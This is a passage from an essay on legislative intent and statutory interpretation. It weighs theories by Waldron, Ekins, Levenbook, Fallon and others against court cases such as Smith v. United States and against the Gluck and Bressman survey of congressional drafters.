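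They argue that a legislature acquires such states through its procedures. In Australia, a minister introduces a bill with a memorandum and a speech explaining its purpose. These become commitments of the parliament, along with committee reports, the text that passes, the rest of the statute book, and facts that anyone legislating on the subject would take for granted. The commitments survive elections. On this view, a judge should read each statute in the way that best fits all of them, giving most weight to statements of purpose.

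In one of their examples, unlike most of Ekins's, legislative intent changes the result. In 2001 the High Court of Australia held that a code of fair procedures in the Migration Act had not displaced the older, judge-made rules of natural justice. Parliament responded with an amendment, which the minister said was meant to make the Act's codes exhaustive. The new section called this code exhaustive "in relation to the matters it deals with". The code's provision on information that officials had to give applicants mentioned only people applying from inside Australia.

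In *Saeed* (2010), the High Court relied partly on the plural "matters" to read a provision as dealing only with applicants inside the country, so people applying from abroad kept the protection of the older rules. Collins and Tan think the parliament intended the opposite, and that the plural should not outweigh the minister's stated purpose.

Waldron would side with the court, because the members voted on the section, not the speech. Collins and Tan have a stronger reply than someone relying on a sponsor's private letter would, since explaining a bill is an official step in passing it. But requiring a minister to explain a bill does not mean that everyone who votes for it adopts the explanation. After *Saeed*, parliament amended the provision that had mentioned only applicants inside the country. On Waldron's view, that was the proper way to change the result.

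The theories can also lead to different readings of the same record, so a judge who wants to follow Congress's intent still has to choose a theory of intent. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination in employment but allowed employers to use ability tests. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the Act could forbid a test that looked neutral but shut out many more people of one race. Rodriguez and Weingast think the court misread the debates, because the moderate senators whose support the bill needed had wanted to protect such tests. Collins and Tan side with the court, because their theory gives more weight to a statute's purpose than to the number of senators who held a view.

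She would also have to decide what counts as one of the legislature's commitments. Collins and Tan describe a narrow set, one that adds debates, and one that adds the courts' own rules of interpretation, but don't choose between them. They do require a judge to treat all of a legislature's statutes from the same period in the same way, which makes it harder to pick a set to suit the case.

More strangely, even if every member had read the migration amendment as the High Court later did, Collins and Tan would still say that the parliament intended the opposite. Pojanowski, who admires their article, wrote in Jotwell that he was not sure that positing an agent whose intentions belong to no person removes the worry about who is responsible for a law. Like Tan's solo work, the article disputes only Waldron's claim about the assembly.

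### A will instead of an intention

Flanagan asks what makes a text a statute. Bratman had proposed that a statute expresses the legislature's intention because it comes from a procedure that the members accept. Some members believe in the procedure, and others go along with it for their salaries or out of fairness.

Flanagan finds two problems with this. A member elected to keep the law exactly as it is would be doing her job by refusing to go along, so nobody could dock her pay. And if the legislature's intention depends on her acceptance, she has a veto over it. Such a member would also be a problem for Ekins's claim that there is a standing intention that all members share.

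The other problem is that an intention is a plan, and a plan has to last. On Bratman's account, it lasts because the members' attitudes towards the procedure stay connected over the years. But an election can replace a left-wing majority with a right-wing one that wants different people to control the agenda, yet last year's statutes remain in force.

Flanagan therefore suggests that an assembly forms a collective will rather than an intention. He compares it to forgiveness. A person can forgive someone silently, just by coming to have the right attitude, and without a plan for the future. An assembly performs a similar mental act when it votes. An official then records the result, and the statute stays in force whatever later members think. A will requires much less coherence over time than an intention, so an assembly can reverse itself after every election and still have willed each of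 its laws. The procedure is the one the majority prefers, but even members who dislike it have to take part, because they belong to the body that holds the power to legislate.

Flanagan's account fits real legislatures better than Ekins's does. It gives a statute an author of sorts, and so conflicts with Waldron's claims that the assembly has no intention beyond its text and that a statute needs no intending author. But it gives a judge almost no help with interpretation, because it explains why "uses a firearm" is part of a statute and leaves the phrase's meaning to other theories. Flanagan also doesn't settle whether a member's share in the collective will might refer to what the drafters had in mind. Waldron could accept nearly all of this and ask what the word "will" adds to the fact that the bill passed.

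### Too simple to have intentions

Poslajko (2025), in *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content*, argues that legislatures are not complex enough to have mental states about anything. His target is what he calls Strong Realism, the view that parliaments have intentions of their own, distinct from those of their members, and that these intentions determine what statutes mean. He considers this view stronger than the one Collins and Tan defend. He also argues that weaker versions of Strong Realism would not give its supporters what they want.

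Collins and Tan's account helps explain why complexity matters. They say that someone who believes cake is food must also have some belief about what food is, and that this belief depends on others. A person has an enormous number of connected beliefs, which help make her thought a thought about cake. Collins and Tan admit that the narrow version of a legislature's commitments is "rather thin" by comparison.

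Those who think assemblies have intentions could reply that a modern statute book, which runs to thousands of pages, is hardly simple. But if the legislature's commitments get their content from what the words on those pages already mean, then the words determine the intention. A judge who read all the statutes together by their conventional meaning would learn the same things as one who looked for the legislature's intention, apart from what the speeches and memoranda add.

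Flanagan's collective will is probably no safer from the complexity objection. A will that certain people should go to prison must be about something, as an intention must, and requiring less coherence leaves fewer connections to give it content. Tan's aggregation escapes the objection more easily, because he is willing to treat the legislature's intention as shorthand for what many people had in mind, and people are complex enough to have intentions. But he must then explain why the thoughts of some members should count as the legislature's.

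Poslajko prefers to treat legislative intent as a useful fiction or as something interpreters construct. This view would support Waldron's claim that the assembly has no intention beyond its text, but Waldron would have reason to be wary of an intention that judges partly create.

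## Whether words can mean something no one meant

If no intention is behind a statute, Waldron says, judges should go by what its words mean. Some legal theorists think this advice is empty, because words mean only what somebody meant by them. On their view, a statute with no intending author would be like a pattern left in sand by the wind, and a judge would have nothing to apply.

### One sentence, several meanings

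A shop owner leaves a new assistant a note that reads "Close the shop at ten." The rules of English give this sentence a meaning no matter who writes it, and philosophers call this its sentence meaning. This meaning is thin, because it doesn't settle whether to close at ten in the morning or ten at night, or whether the assistant may open again at five past.

The speaker's meaning is ten in the morning, because the owner has a funeral to attend. But he forgot to mention the funeral, and the shop normally stays open until late. A reasonable reader in the assistant's position would infer that he meant ten at night and wanted the shop shut until the next day. If she locks up at ten that night, she has misunderstood him, but he can hardly blame her.

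In ordinary talk, what a speaker's words literally mean and what he conveys by them usually coincide. Fallon (2019), in *The Statutory Interpretation Muddle*, points out that they can differ greatly, as when someone says "Alex was a big help" ironically and conveys that Alex was no help at all. Philosophers of language mostly agree that a speaker's intentions affect what he conveys, but disagree about how.

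Textualists favor the meaning a reasonable reader would give the text. Waldron starts from the conventional meaning of the words, but he needs more than bare sentence meaning, because the assistant couldn't work out from that alone when to go home.

### The argument that every text needs an author

Larry Alexander and Saikrishna Prakash, two American law professors, argue that no one can interpret a text without reference to what its author meant. They hold that a text is a code that an author chose in order to convey an idea, and Alexander writes in *Telepathic law* that "No set of symbols self-declares the code that it is." The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong sets out and rejects their arguments in *Word Meaning in Legal Interpretation* (2005).

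One argument is that a reader can't tell what a writer meant by "canard" without knowing which language he intended to use, because the word means a duck in French and a fib in English. In another, people debate whether marks on the ground shaped like the letters c, a and t mean a tabby, any feline or a jazz musician, until they learn that water dripping off a building made the marks. Alexander and Prakash think the debate should then stop, because without an author there is no meaning. They also use the example of Mrs. Malaprop, a character who muddles her words. When she asks for the "autobahn" beside the sofa, you understand her and fetch the ottoman.

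Sinnott-Armstrong answers that Mrs. Malaprop meant the ottoman, but the word she used, "autobahn", still means a German highway, which is how everyone knows she made a mistake. He then imagines that lightning scars the letters STOP into a tree at an intersection. Local drivers get used to stopping there, and one day a driver who doesn't stop causes a crash. He thinks a court could sensibly hold that driver liable, although nobody meant anything by the marks.

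Alexander and Prakash suggest that the drivers must be imagining an author. But people can imagine what an author would have meant by STOP only because they already know the word. If the lightning had left a Chinese character, imagining an author wouldn't help a driver who couldn't read Chinese.

This reply succeeds, but part of the point about languages still stands. Some fact has to make English the right language for reading an act of Congress. Waldron can say that the members all intend to legislate in English. He has no reason to deny that intention, and it leaves open what they meant by any particular word.

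The dripping water example also mixes up meaning with authority, which makes it seem stronger than it is. If a leaking pipe stained the shop wall with "Close the shop at ten", the assistant could understand the words but would have no reason to close, because nobody entitled to give her orders had written them. Congress did vote for the firearm statute, so there is no such doubt about the statute's authority.

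Language Log's *The meaning of meaning* quotes a different example from the literary scholar Stanley Fish. An anonymous note tells him that a friend has betrayed him, and he can't tell whether it is a warning, a slander or a cruel joke until he finds out who sent it. He is right about that, but he already understands the accusation and lacks only the sender's reason for making it. Readers of a statute don't have to work out whether it is meant seriously.

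### What the literal words leave out

Ekins has a more modest argument that is harder to answer. Even if words have meanings of their own, the literal meaning of a sentence does not fully determine what a person says by using it. Readers have to fill in "at night" and "until morning", and Ekins thinks they do this by working out what the speaker intended.

Goldsworthy points out, against Scalia and Garner, that most linguists and philosophers of language think context matters mainly because it is evidence of what an author had in mind. He also notes that the two textualists approve of an opinion by Judge Jerome Frank, who refused to read a tax statute as preventing double taxation because "A short sentence would have done the trick." Frank was inferring what Congress meant from what it could easily have written.

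A Canadian case shows that courts do have to fill such gaps. *Beyond Legislative Intent* (Levenbook, 2024) describes a by-law that required drug shops to be "closed at 10 p.m." every day of the week. One company closed its shop at ten, reopened it a few minutes later and claimed to have complied. The court disagreed, as almost anyone would. Ekins can explain the decision by saying the lawmakers meant the shops to stay shut, but Waldron needs an explanation that works even if they had no shared intention.

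Waldron answers that legislators vote on words knowing the conventions by which other people will read them. Someone voting for the by-law expects shopkeepers to understand "closed at 10 p.m." as she does, because they speak the same language. One of her colleagues may want shop workers to get some sleep while another wants to please a rival business, and both can rely on the same reading. These members all have intentions, but their expectations about how the by-law will be read depend on a meaning the words already have.

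Conventions can give words a meaning no one intended only if they include more than dictionary definitions. No dictionary states, for example, that a shop required to close at ten must stay closed until morning.

### Meaning without a speaker

In *Sovereignty in Silence* (1990), Heidi Hurd argues that we should not think of statutes as having a speaker at all, since they cannot meet the conditions for communication and do not need to. On the account associated with the philosopher Paul Grice, a communicator wants an audience to respond, wants them to recognize that he wants this, and wants their recognition to be part of why they respond. The shop owner wants all this from his assistant. Hurd denies that legislatures stand in that relation to citizens.

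She suggests treating a statute as a description of the best legal arrangement on some subject. Readers would then understand it by discovering the moral facts that make the arrangement best, and would value the legislature as a reliable adviser. She offers this model as an illustration and does not defend the political theory behind it.

Waldron can use her criticism of the communication model but not the model she proposes instead. People need a conscription law because they disagree about who ought to serve. If they had to find the moral facts about fair exemptions before they could understand the law, they would face the same disagreement the law was supposed to settle.

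Levenbook offers something closer to what he needs. She borrows the word "impliciture" from the philosopher Kent Bach for content that is implicit in what someone says, such as "until morning" in the by-law. Bach thinks a speaker has to mean this content, but Levenbook disagrees. She imagines a party where the departing guests tell their host, "I've had a wonderful evening." Alfred, who thinks they are reminiscing, says that he has had a wonderful evening too, meaning one he once spent elsewhere. He has arguably praised the party without meaning to.

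On her account, competent readers share norms that produce such content in statutes, and these norms make no reference to what a legislature intended. She proposes four:

- **Normality.** Readers assume the normal kind of act or thing unless the text specifies another. In an old fictional example, a law of Bologna against "drawing blood in the streets" covers people who fight with swords but not a surgeon treating an emergency.
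- **Unity of subject.** Readers assume the subject stays the same until a new heading or section number marks a change. One paragraph of a US statute bans making counterfeit American money, so the next paragraph, on possessing counterfeit money, also concerns American money.
- **Relevance.** Readers treat titles and headings as part of the message. A Massachusetts rule about injuries from ice and snow appears under "Repair of Ways and Bridges", which implies that the ice is outdoors.
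- **Limitation to jurisdiction.** Readers assume a law applies within the lawmaker's territory. A British act of 1934 against cruelty in rodeos has no bearing on Texas.

Many intentionalists would answer that these norms are just ways of inferring what a legislature probably meant. Levenbook replies that any such inference needs standards to separate reasonable guesses from unreasonable ones. Those standards can't themselves refer to what it is reasonable to infer, or the account would be circular. They must rest on something else, such as how shops normally close, and she argues that this already gives the text its meaning, so inferring an intention adds nothing.

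She also points out that members can read a bill before voting on it and know what it will mean if it passes unchanged. Theories that make meaning depend on the legislature's intention have trouble explaining this, since the legislature hasn't formed an intention before the vote. The drafters may have had intentions, but the legislature might not share them. Her point fits Waldron's answer well, because his legislators, when deciding how to vote, have to know how others will read the words.

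These norms may exist only because speakers usually mean certain things by certain phrases. Levenbook allows that speakers' habits help form them, but readers' habits do too. Waldron can accept that human intentions did much to shape English. He denies only that a particular assembly had a further intention when it used English to make a law.

The weakness of Levenbook's account is that competent readers don't always agree. The highest court in Massachusetts applied the ice rule to a nurse who slipped in July on a kitchen floor, where her employer had dropped ice while defrosting a refrigerator. Levenbook thinks the decision was too literal, and she is probably right, but the judges were competent readers too. She also admits that her list of norms is incomplete, and she gives the norms no weights, so it is unclear what a reader should do when they conflict.

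### Fallon's challenge to both sides

Suppose three partners own the shop and all sign the note. One is thinking of the funeral, another of the usual closing time, and the third signs without reading it. If the assistant asks what the owners meant by "ten", there may be no true answer.

Fallon argues that disputed statutes are generally like this. He contrasts them with two parents who agree to tell their daughter Carol that she is grounded for two weeks. When Carol asks whether she can still go to church, either parent can answer for both, because both had taken it for granted that she could. Legislators typically share no such assumptions about the points that people later dispute.

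He directs this at textualists as much as at their opponents. He observes that most textualists agree that legislatures lack the communicative intentions a person has, yet treat a statute as though it had a speaker. They invent an intention, or a reasonable person who understands one, and present the result as a fact about language. Fallon thinks disputed cases almost never contain such a fact. In his view, judges are choosing among possible meanings, and should ask which choice would make their own power, and the government's, most legitimate.

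The philosopher Scott Soames (2023), in *Response to Richard Fallon*, replies that assertions work like promises. A promise binds a person to what others could justifiably take him to have promised, whatever he privately had in mind. Soames imagines ten lawmakers, six of whom vote for a text. Each has a private reading, but by voting each commits himself to whatever a knowledgeable hearer would be justified in taking the lawmakers to mean. That meaning becomes law even if it matches none of the private readings.

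This explains well how a group with no common thought can still produce a definite meaning. Waldron would accept much of it, though he would object to Soames's hearer also consulting the legislative history. But the explanation assumes that informed hearers would settle on one meaning, and Fallon is writing about cases where they don't.

Fallon's claim is most convincing in light of how cases reach a high court. Nobody would have litigated the meaning of "uses a firearm" if John Angus Smith had shot the undercover officer. His case reached the judges only because the words didn't plainly include or exclude what he had done. Most statutes can therefore be clear most of the time, even if the list of hard cases is long.

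### A gun for two ounces of cocaine

The gun Smith offered for two ounces of cocaine was a MAC-10 modified to fire automatically. Using a firearm in a drug crime normally added five years to a sentence, but the statute added thirty for a gun of this kind.

A judge can work out part of a statute's meaning from convention. In *Smith v. United States*, O'Connor (1993), writing for the majority, cited dictionaries that defined "use" as "to employ" or "to convert to one's service", and Smith had certainly employed his gun to get drugs. Scalia's dissent relied on how people talk. When we hear that someone uses a cane, we assume it helps him walk, not that it hangs in his hallway as a decoration. Levenbook sides with Scalia because people normally acquire guns as weapons, so her normality norm fills in "as a weapon".

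O'Connor replied that the first use to come to mind need not be the only one. She noted that the most infamous use of a cane in American history was to beat Senator Charles Sumner in the Senate in 1856. She also pointed out that someone who clubs a victim with a pistol is not using it for its intended purpose, which is firing, yet no federal appeals court had ever doubted that this was use. Scalia's idea of normal use must therefore include clubbing but exclude barter, and it is hard to find a convention of English that draws the line exactly there.

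Her best argument came from the rest of the section. The next subsection lets the government seize guns that people intended to be "used" in various crimes, some of which consist of selling or exporting guns illegally, so trading a gun plainly counts as using it there. Levenbook's norms of unity and relevance seem to support giving "used" the same sense in the provision on sentences. But Levenbook could answer that readers can tell from the list of sales crimes that "used" has an unusually wide sense in the subsection on seizures, and that the provision on sentences contains no such signal. Both readings follow from conventions that competent readers share, and Levenbook's list does not rank those conventions.

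A judge might then look at purpose. O'Connor quoted another court, which could not imagine why Congress would have wanted to exclude barter, since any gun makes a drug deal more dangerous. She mentioned a man in an earlier case who had arranged to trade his MAC-10 for drug-making chemicals. When police stopped him for a traffic violation, he shot a deputy sheriff with it.

That is a fair reason for punishing barter, and a judge can recognize it without knowing what any legislator was thinking. It applies equally to a dealer who accepts a gun as payment, since he too brings a gun into a drug deal. Yet in *Watson v. United States* (2007) the Supreme Court held that such a dealer does not "use" the gun. The purpose had not changed between the two cases, but the Court thought it unnatural to say that a person uses a thing by receiving it. The purpose gave the judges a reason to read "use" broadly,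 but it did not determine how broad the reading should be.

The remaining help comes from imagining an author who chooses words carefully. O'Connor reasoned that if Congress had wanted to punish only the use of guns as weapons, it could have written "as a weapon". But an author who wanted to include barter could just as easily have written "for any purpose", and Levenbook advises drafters to spell out anything unusual they want to cover. The justices were arguing about which reading a careful author would have treated as the default, which determines whether the missing words count for or against Smith.

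Imagining a single author also obscures the change in Congress's membership. Congress wrote the original provision in 1968 for crimes of violence and added drug trafficking in 1986. Scalia thought this addition would be a peculiar way to widen the meaning of "use". O'Connor answered that, whatever the earlier Congress had meant, the Congress of 1986 used the word broadly. A single author could be asked whether she had changed her mind, but the two Congresses were different groups of people, and the later one had kept a word it inherited.

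### What a judge may use next

A judge who accepts Waldron's argument can use nearly everything the justices used: dictionaries, ordinary speech, neighboring provisions and any purpose a reader can gather from the statute itself. None of these requires her to find out what members of Congress were thinking. In *Smith*, these sources support two defensible readings.

Greenberg's *Legislation as Communication?* (2011) distinguishes what a legislature said, what it meant, what its text publicly means, what it wanted the law to become and several other things. Linguistics can tell these apart, but it probably can't show which of them determines people's legal obligations. Deciding that takes moral and political reasons, such as fairness to the people who have to obey.

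One reason Waldron gives for starting with the text is that the members voted on it as equals. But they voted as equals on "uses a firearm" whichever way a judge reads it, so this reason doesn't favor either reading.

A follower of Waldron could turn to the rule of lenity, a general legal rule under which courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Smith and the dissent both appealed to it, but the majority didn't think the doubt was serious enough. She could disagree with the majority without making any claim about what Congress intended, because the rule rests on fairness to the defendant, who in this case faced thirty extra years in prison. She would be choosing a meaning on grounds of legitimacy, as Fallon recommends, but under a rule that courts had announced long before Smith's offense.

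Many judges would rather ask what a reasonable author would have meant. If this author is only a competent speaker of English, Waldron has no reason to object. The judge works out what such a speaker would mean by consulting the conventions of the language, so she could reach the same result without imagining an author. In the same way, the drivers have to know the word STOP before they can imagine someone writing it on the tree.

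Giving the reasonable author views about policy, however, brings intention back into interpretation, but the judge has to supply much of that intention herself, as with Ekins's reasonable legislator. Soames, for example, treats the Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment as a rational agent that guaranteed "colorblind" civil rights, and he argues that this guarantee came to cover public schools within a few decades, as public education spread. He may have good historical grounds, but the imagined agent has to take many steps to get from the words "privileges or immunities" to that conclusion.

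She can check whether this has happened by restating her reason without mentioning the author. "Congress would have wanted to punish barter" becomes "people who pay for drugs with guns are dangerous enough to deserve thirty years". Smith's lawyers could have disputed that directly by pointing out that he had never threatened anyone with the gun he was trying to trade.

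## Whether real legislatures and courts fit the argument

A judge who follows Waldron keeps to the enacted words partly because hundreds of legislators are supposed to have worked on them together. In most countries, a much smaller group does that work. Waldron repeats political scientists' observations that parliaments on the British model seldom reject a cabinet bill or pass any other kind, and that committees and their chairs have most of the power in American legislatures.

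Many of the people who draft statutes are unelected. Congress had no staff for its first six decades, as Cross (2020) notes, but it has since become much larger and more complex. If unelected lawyers choose the wording and members approve it unread, the text may contain little of the varied knowledge that Waldron thinks a large assembly brings together.

### What congressional drafters said

The fullest evidence about how Congress drafts bills comes from *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), by the American law professors Gluck and Bressman. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, they interviewed 137 congressional staff, most of them lawyers who help draft bills, and asked each the same 171 questions. Fifty-four of the staff worked for Democrats, 52 worked for Republicans, and 31 held nonpartisan jobs, mostly in the Offices of Legislative Counsel, which employ Congress's professional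 drafters.

The 137 staff interviewed were volunteers from a pool of about 650. The sample was not random, because no list exists of which staff draft bills. The volunteers were older than the comparison group and had attended higher-ranked law schools. Gluck and Bressman interviewed no members of Congress, so their evidence about members is second-hand.

Staff said that members help decide policy but rarely deal with wording. Committee staff settle the outline of a bill, sometimes as bullet points, and professional drafters turn much of it into statutory language. One person said that even the best members read only summaries. In some committees, including the Senate Finance Committee, members vote on a "conceptual" document that describes the bill in ordinary language, and never on the statutory text. The whole chamber votes on the text later.

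The staff valued legislative history highly, and 92 percent thought it useful to a court that wants to know what Congress intended. But they trusted some records much more than others:

| Type of record | Very reliable | Not reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Conference reports, on reconciling House and Senate versions | 71% | 4% |
| Committee reports supporting the bill | 69% | 2% |
| Committee reports opposing it | 29% | 19% |
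| Hearing transcripts | 20% | 27% |
| Floor statements supporting the bill | 14% | 24% |
| Floor statements by party leaders | 12% | 34% |
| Floor statements opposing the bill | 7% | 47% |

Committee staff write much of the legislative history, so they have a reason to think well of it. However, 79 percent of the professional drafters, who generally don't write it, also thought it useful to courts. Most of the staff wanted legislative history to limit judges' discretion and disliked the idea of judges adapting statutes to new needs.

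Gluck and Bressman also asked about canons, the rules of thumb that judges use to interpret statutes. Under one canon, judges assume that no word in a statute is redundant. Most staff knew it, but 18 percent said it rarely applies in practice and another 45 percent said it only sometimes does. Drafters often repeat themselves to be safe, or because a senator or lobbyist wants a particular word included. One bill already covered "medical service providers", but its drafters had to add "hospitals" to satisfy interested groups. A judge who applied the canon might conclude that hospitals are not medical service providers.

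Judges also assume that a word keeps the same meaning throughout a statute. More than 93 percent of staff said that drafters aim for this, and about 96 percent said so for a word repeated within one section, as "use" was in *Smith*. But different committees often write different parts of a large bill with little communication between them. Only 9 percent said that drafters usually aim for consistency across statutes on unrelated subjects. Over half said that drafters rarely or never use dictionaries.

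In the second part of their study *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Bressman and Gluck report that Congress's staffing, structure and procedures influence the details of drafting more than the courts' rules do.

Waldron can ignore the finding about dictionaries, since people who never consult one still share a language. The other two canons are harder for him to use. English speakers often repeat themselves, so the canon against redundancy reflects how a careful author writes more than how English works. If the real drafters don't write that way, a judge who uses the canon needs some other reason for it. Fairness to the defendant provides such a reason for the rule of lenity, even though Gluck and Bressman found that the rule had little connection with how Congress drafts.

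The staff's answers about ambiguity support Waldron's claim that the assembly has no intention beyond its text. Ninety-nine percent said that statutes are ambiguous because legislators need to reach consensus, and 77 percent cited a lack of knowledge about the best answer. In such cases Congress may have made no unstated decision for a judge to find, as Fallon says of disputed statutes generally. But 15 percent volunteered that some details are unsuitable for a statute even when the drafters have agreed on them. They put those details in the committee report, where a judge who reads only the text will miss them.

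### Voting on a text that few have read

Gluck and Bressman argue that if the final vote is all that makes the text special, the constitutional case for reading nothing else is "a very spare formalism". This criticism does not necessarily defeat Waldron's argument from equal votes, which depends on members having equal votes on the text and not on how closely they read it. It is a bigger problem for his argument from good judgment, because if members pool their knowledge while discussing a summary, the statute contains that knowledge only if the drafters accurately turned the summary into legal language.

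Robert Katzmann, a federal judge, concluded that courts should read what legislators read. He argued that Congress in effect adopts the materials that a bill's main sponsors consider useful for understanding it. Manning (2016), in *Why Does Congress Vote on Some Texts But Not Others?*, asks why Congress then votes only on the bill. Committee reports are finished before the final vote, so members could easily vote on them too. They still do not, even after textualists have attacked legislative history for three decades. Manning wonders whether the members whose votes decide the outcome doubt that the reports would pass.

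This is a good reason not to treat a report as law. But the staff offered a less suspicious explanation. They said reports contain examples and background that would make a statute too bulky. A member might be happy for a judge to read an example without wanting it to have the force of law.

*Good Intentions*, an article in the Houston Law Review, argues that a member's vote often shows an intent to defer to the experts who studied the bill. Members surely do defer in this way. But a member who trusts a committee's judgment that a bill is worth passing has not adopted every sentence of the committee's report, just as a patient who agrees to an operation because she trusts her surgeon has not agreed to everything in the surgeon's notes.

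### Would a new democracy want hundreds of legislators?

Waldron replies to the objection about committees and cabinets by predicting that political scientists would still recommend a chamber of hundreds to a new democracy. Even if he is right, those experts may value large legislatures for reasons unrelated to drafting. A large chamber gives every district a member and is harder to bribe. Mill wanted a parliament of hundreds that could not alter the wording of bills, so someone who agreed with him could give the advice Waldron expects.

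Waldron also admits that size is not enough. China's National People's Congress has nearly three thousand members, but he doubts that they share real power equally. To show that a large assembly contributes to its laws, he would need evidence of what its members can do.

In the survey, senators and outside groups got drafters to add particular words by making those words a condition of their support. A member from a farming district can therefore tell the committee chair that she will vote no unless farm workers get an exemption, and leave a professional drafter to find the words. This kind of bargaining answers the objection better than Waldron's prediction does, but only where members can realistically vote no. It works less well for a British backbencher who almost always votes with her party.

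Waldron describes a common instinct that lawmaking should happen "in or under the authority of" a large assembly. Lawmaking can be under an assembly's authority even if a cabinet writes every bill. That is enough for the argument from equal votes, but it does not show whether hundreds of people improved the wording.

### Reading the record by Congress's own rules

Many textualists argue that judges may not rely on committee reports, because these never go through the steps that Article I, section 7 of the US Constitution requires for a bill. In *The Constitution and Legislative History*, Nourse (2014) answers that section 5 lets each house set its own rules, which makes it legitimate to use the records those rules produce. She also points out that Congress never enacted the canons that textualists prefer.

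Nourse wants judges to learn Congress's rules so that they can tell which records matter. For example, she criticizes an opinion in which Justice William Rehnquist interpreted the Civil Rights Act of 1964 partly through the statements of senators who had filibustered it, talking at length to prevent a vote. They were poor guides to the bill's meaning because they wanted to stop it. The congressional staff also gave their lowest rating to floor statements by a bill's opponents.

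The rules can also explain odd wording. Gluck and Bressman cite Nourse's argument that once a bill's supporters have won the vote to end a filibuster, they will accept amendments that repeat what the bill already says to get it passed. A judge who didn't know this might invent a separate meaning for the repeated words.

Procedural rules could even help a judge decide the loggers' case. When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, a conference committee reconciles them, and the rules generally forbid it to change what both houses had already agreed on. Suppose both versions of a conscription bill exempted "farm workers" but differed about students. The committee resolves the difference over students and, while tidying the language, changes "farm workers" to "agricultural workers". Both houses then pass the bill. A logger argues that the new phrase must be broader, because otherwise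 nobody would have changed it. A judge who knows the rules can answer that the committee had no power to widen the exemption.

Nourse reaches this answer from votes and rules, without asking what any legislator was thinking, so Waldron has little reason to object. His own account of why assemblies need fixed texts begins with their rules of order. Nourse thinks Congress plans through its procedures and in that sense has intentions, but she considers "intent" a misleading word for what is really context.

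Waldron and Nourse would disagree if the record contradicted the text. If a statute exempted "agricultural workers" and that term plainly included loggers, Waldron would have to exempt loggers, because both houses voted for those words in the end. The houses' power to make rules of procedure doesn't let them change a statute's meaning by following or breaking those rules. Committees sometimes exceed their limits, and the houses can waive the rules or let the change pass. So Nourse's method gives a judge better context for interpreting unclear words, but it doesn't justify overriding clear ones.

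### Courts that call intention a fiction

John Manning, a Harvard law professor, has called for interpretation "without the pretense of legislative intent". Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, argues that textualists, legal realists, followers of Dworkin and many who read statutes by their purposes share his doubt that Congress decided the hard questions that reach court, though their theories are usually treated as rivals. Scalia and Manning (2012), in *A Dialogue on Statutory and Constitutional Interpretation*, would have judges follow a reasonable reader's understanding of the text, as textualists do, instead of looking for legislative intent.

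Manning does not think the drafting survey changes this. Even if members learn about bills from committee reports, he argues, a survey cannot settle what counts as Congress's decision. He wants judges to argue openly about which method best respects the legislature. Textualists say that close attention to words lets legislators set the terms of a compromise, while their opponents say that Congress makes policy and judges should help it succeed. Waldron's argument from equal votes is one contribution to that debate.

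In *Lacey v Attorney-General (Qld)* (2011), the High Court of Australia called legislative intention a fiction. It kept the phrase but used it to mean that a judge had followed the accepted rules of interpretation, which drafters and courts both know. The American survey suggests that a court should check whether drafters actually know them. Australian legislation also tells judges to prefer the reading that best achieves an Act's purpose, and it lets them consult ministers' speeches in some circumstances. Rejecting the idea of a collective legislative mind therefore changed little about how Australian judges can interpret statutes.

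Sales defended the older British view in his 2019 lecture, but he conceded that legislative intention is partly a fiction and that the private aims of individual legislators do not govern a statute's meaning. He thought the fiction useful, just as it is useful to speak of "the people" having a will in a democracy. He also argued, as Waldron might, that reading statutes by shared rules of language gives members fair notice of what they are voting for and so promotes "equality of voice and vote".

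They differ over what a judge should do when a statute's text doesn't settle a case. Sales lists five questions she might ask. Suppose a conscription act of 1950 exempts "agricultural workers", and a logger challenges his call-up today. In 1950 the law treated forestry and farming separately, and legislators were mainly worried about food. Other statutes have since classed forestry as agriculture, and today's legislators are worried about timber.

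| What the judge asks | Is the logger exempt? |
|---|---|
| What is the best policy, if Parliament left the choice to the court? | Depends on the judge |
| Which reading best fits the law today? | Yes |
| Which reading best fitted the law in 1950? | No |
| What would the 1950 Parliament have decided about loggers? | Probably not |
| What would today's Parliament decide? | Probably yes |

Sales defends asking what the 1950 Parliament would have decided because he fears that judges will otherwise read their own values into statutes. But asking how the act fitted the law of 1950 restrains a judge in much the same way, without requiring her to imagine what Parliament would have done. If the law of 1950 doesn't help, she can still ask Sales's question, but by his own account she must then imagine a reasonable legislator, whose views will partly reflect her own.

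His worry is more serious if a court replaces intention with today's idea of a sensible result. He says German courts look for a statute's reasonable purpose in doubtful cases and feel less bound by its wording as the statute ages. Waldron's view does not lead to this approach, because a statute's age does not change the words the members voted on.

### What a judge would do differently

A court that stops relying on legislative intention can still read committee reports, but it needs a different reason for doing so. Manning describes law professor Peter Strauss's argument that when a judge must use her discretion anyway, she shows more respect for the legislature if she first learns how its members analyzed the problem. The report then informs her choice without settling it. If she rejects the report's reading, she has to explain why hers is better, but she has not disobeyed Congress.

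Congress will probably keep producing these records whatever the courts do. Staff told Gluck and Bressman that they also write them to guide government agencies and explain bills to other members. The Congressional Research Service published *Federal Legislative History*, a new guide to researching these records for congressional staff, in May 2025.

Judges would also have to defend their choices more openly. Waldron thinks the first virtue of a legislature is that everyone knows it makes law, whereas courts make law while telling the public they only apply it. A judge who chooses between two reasonable readings and then says Congress intended the one she chose makes her part in the decision harder to see.

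Dropping a claim about legislative intention can change who decides what a statute means. For forty years, American courts often deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, on the presumption that Congress meant the agency to fill the gap. This practice, called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case, was one of the rules that congressional drafters knew best. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court called the presumption a fiction and ended the practice. Judges now decide what unclear statutes mean, even where drafters had deliberately left the question to an agency.

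The effect on ordinary cases is probably smaller. Nelson (2005), a law professor at Virginia, agrees with Manning that Congress has no brain of its own. One practical difference he sees is that intentionalists are more willing than textualists to use background legal principles to soften a rule that looks strict on its face. But a textualist judge can use such principles too, for example to acquit the traveller who fell asleep in the station.

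A recent British case shows that much statutory interpretation needs no theory of legislative intention. In *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that "man", "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex. It relied heavily on how the Act's provisions fit together, including those on pregnancy, and on how earlier legislation had used the same words. Critics of the decision can challenge those arguments without deciding whether Parliament has intentions beyond the text it enacts.

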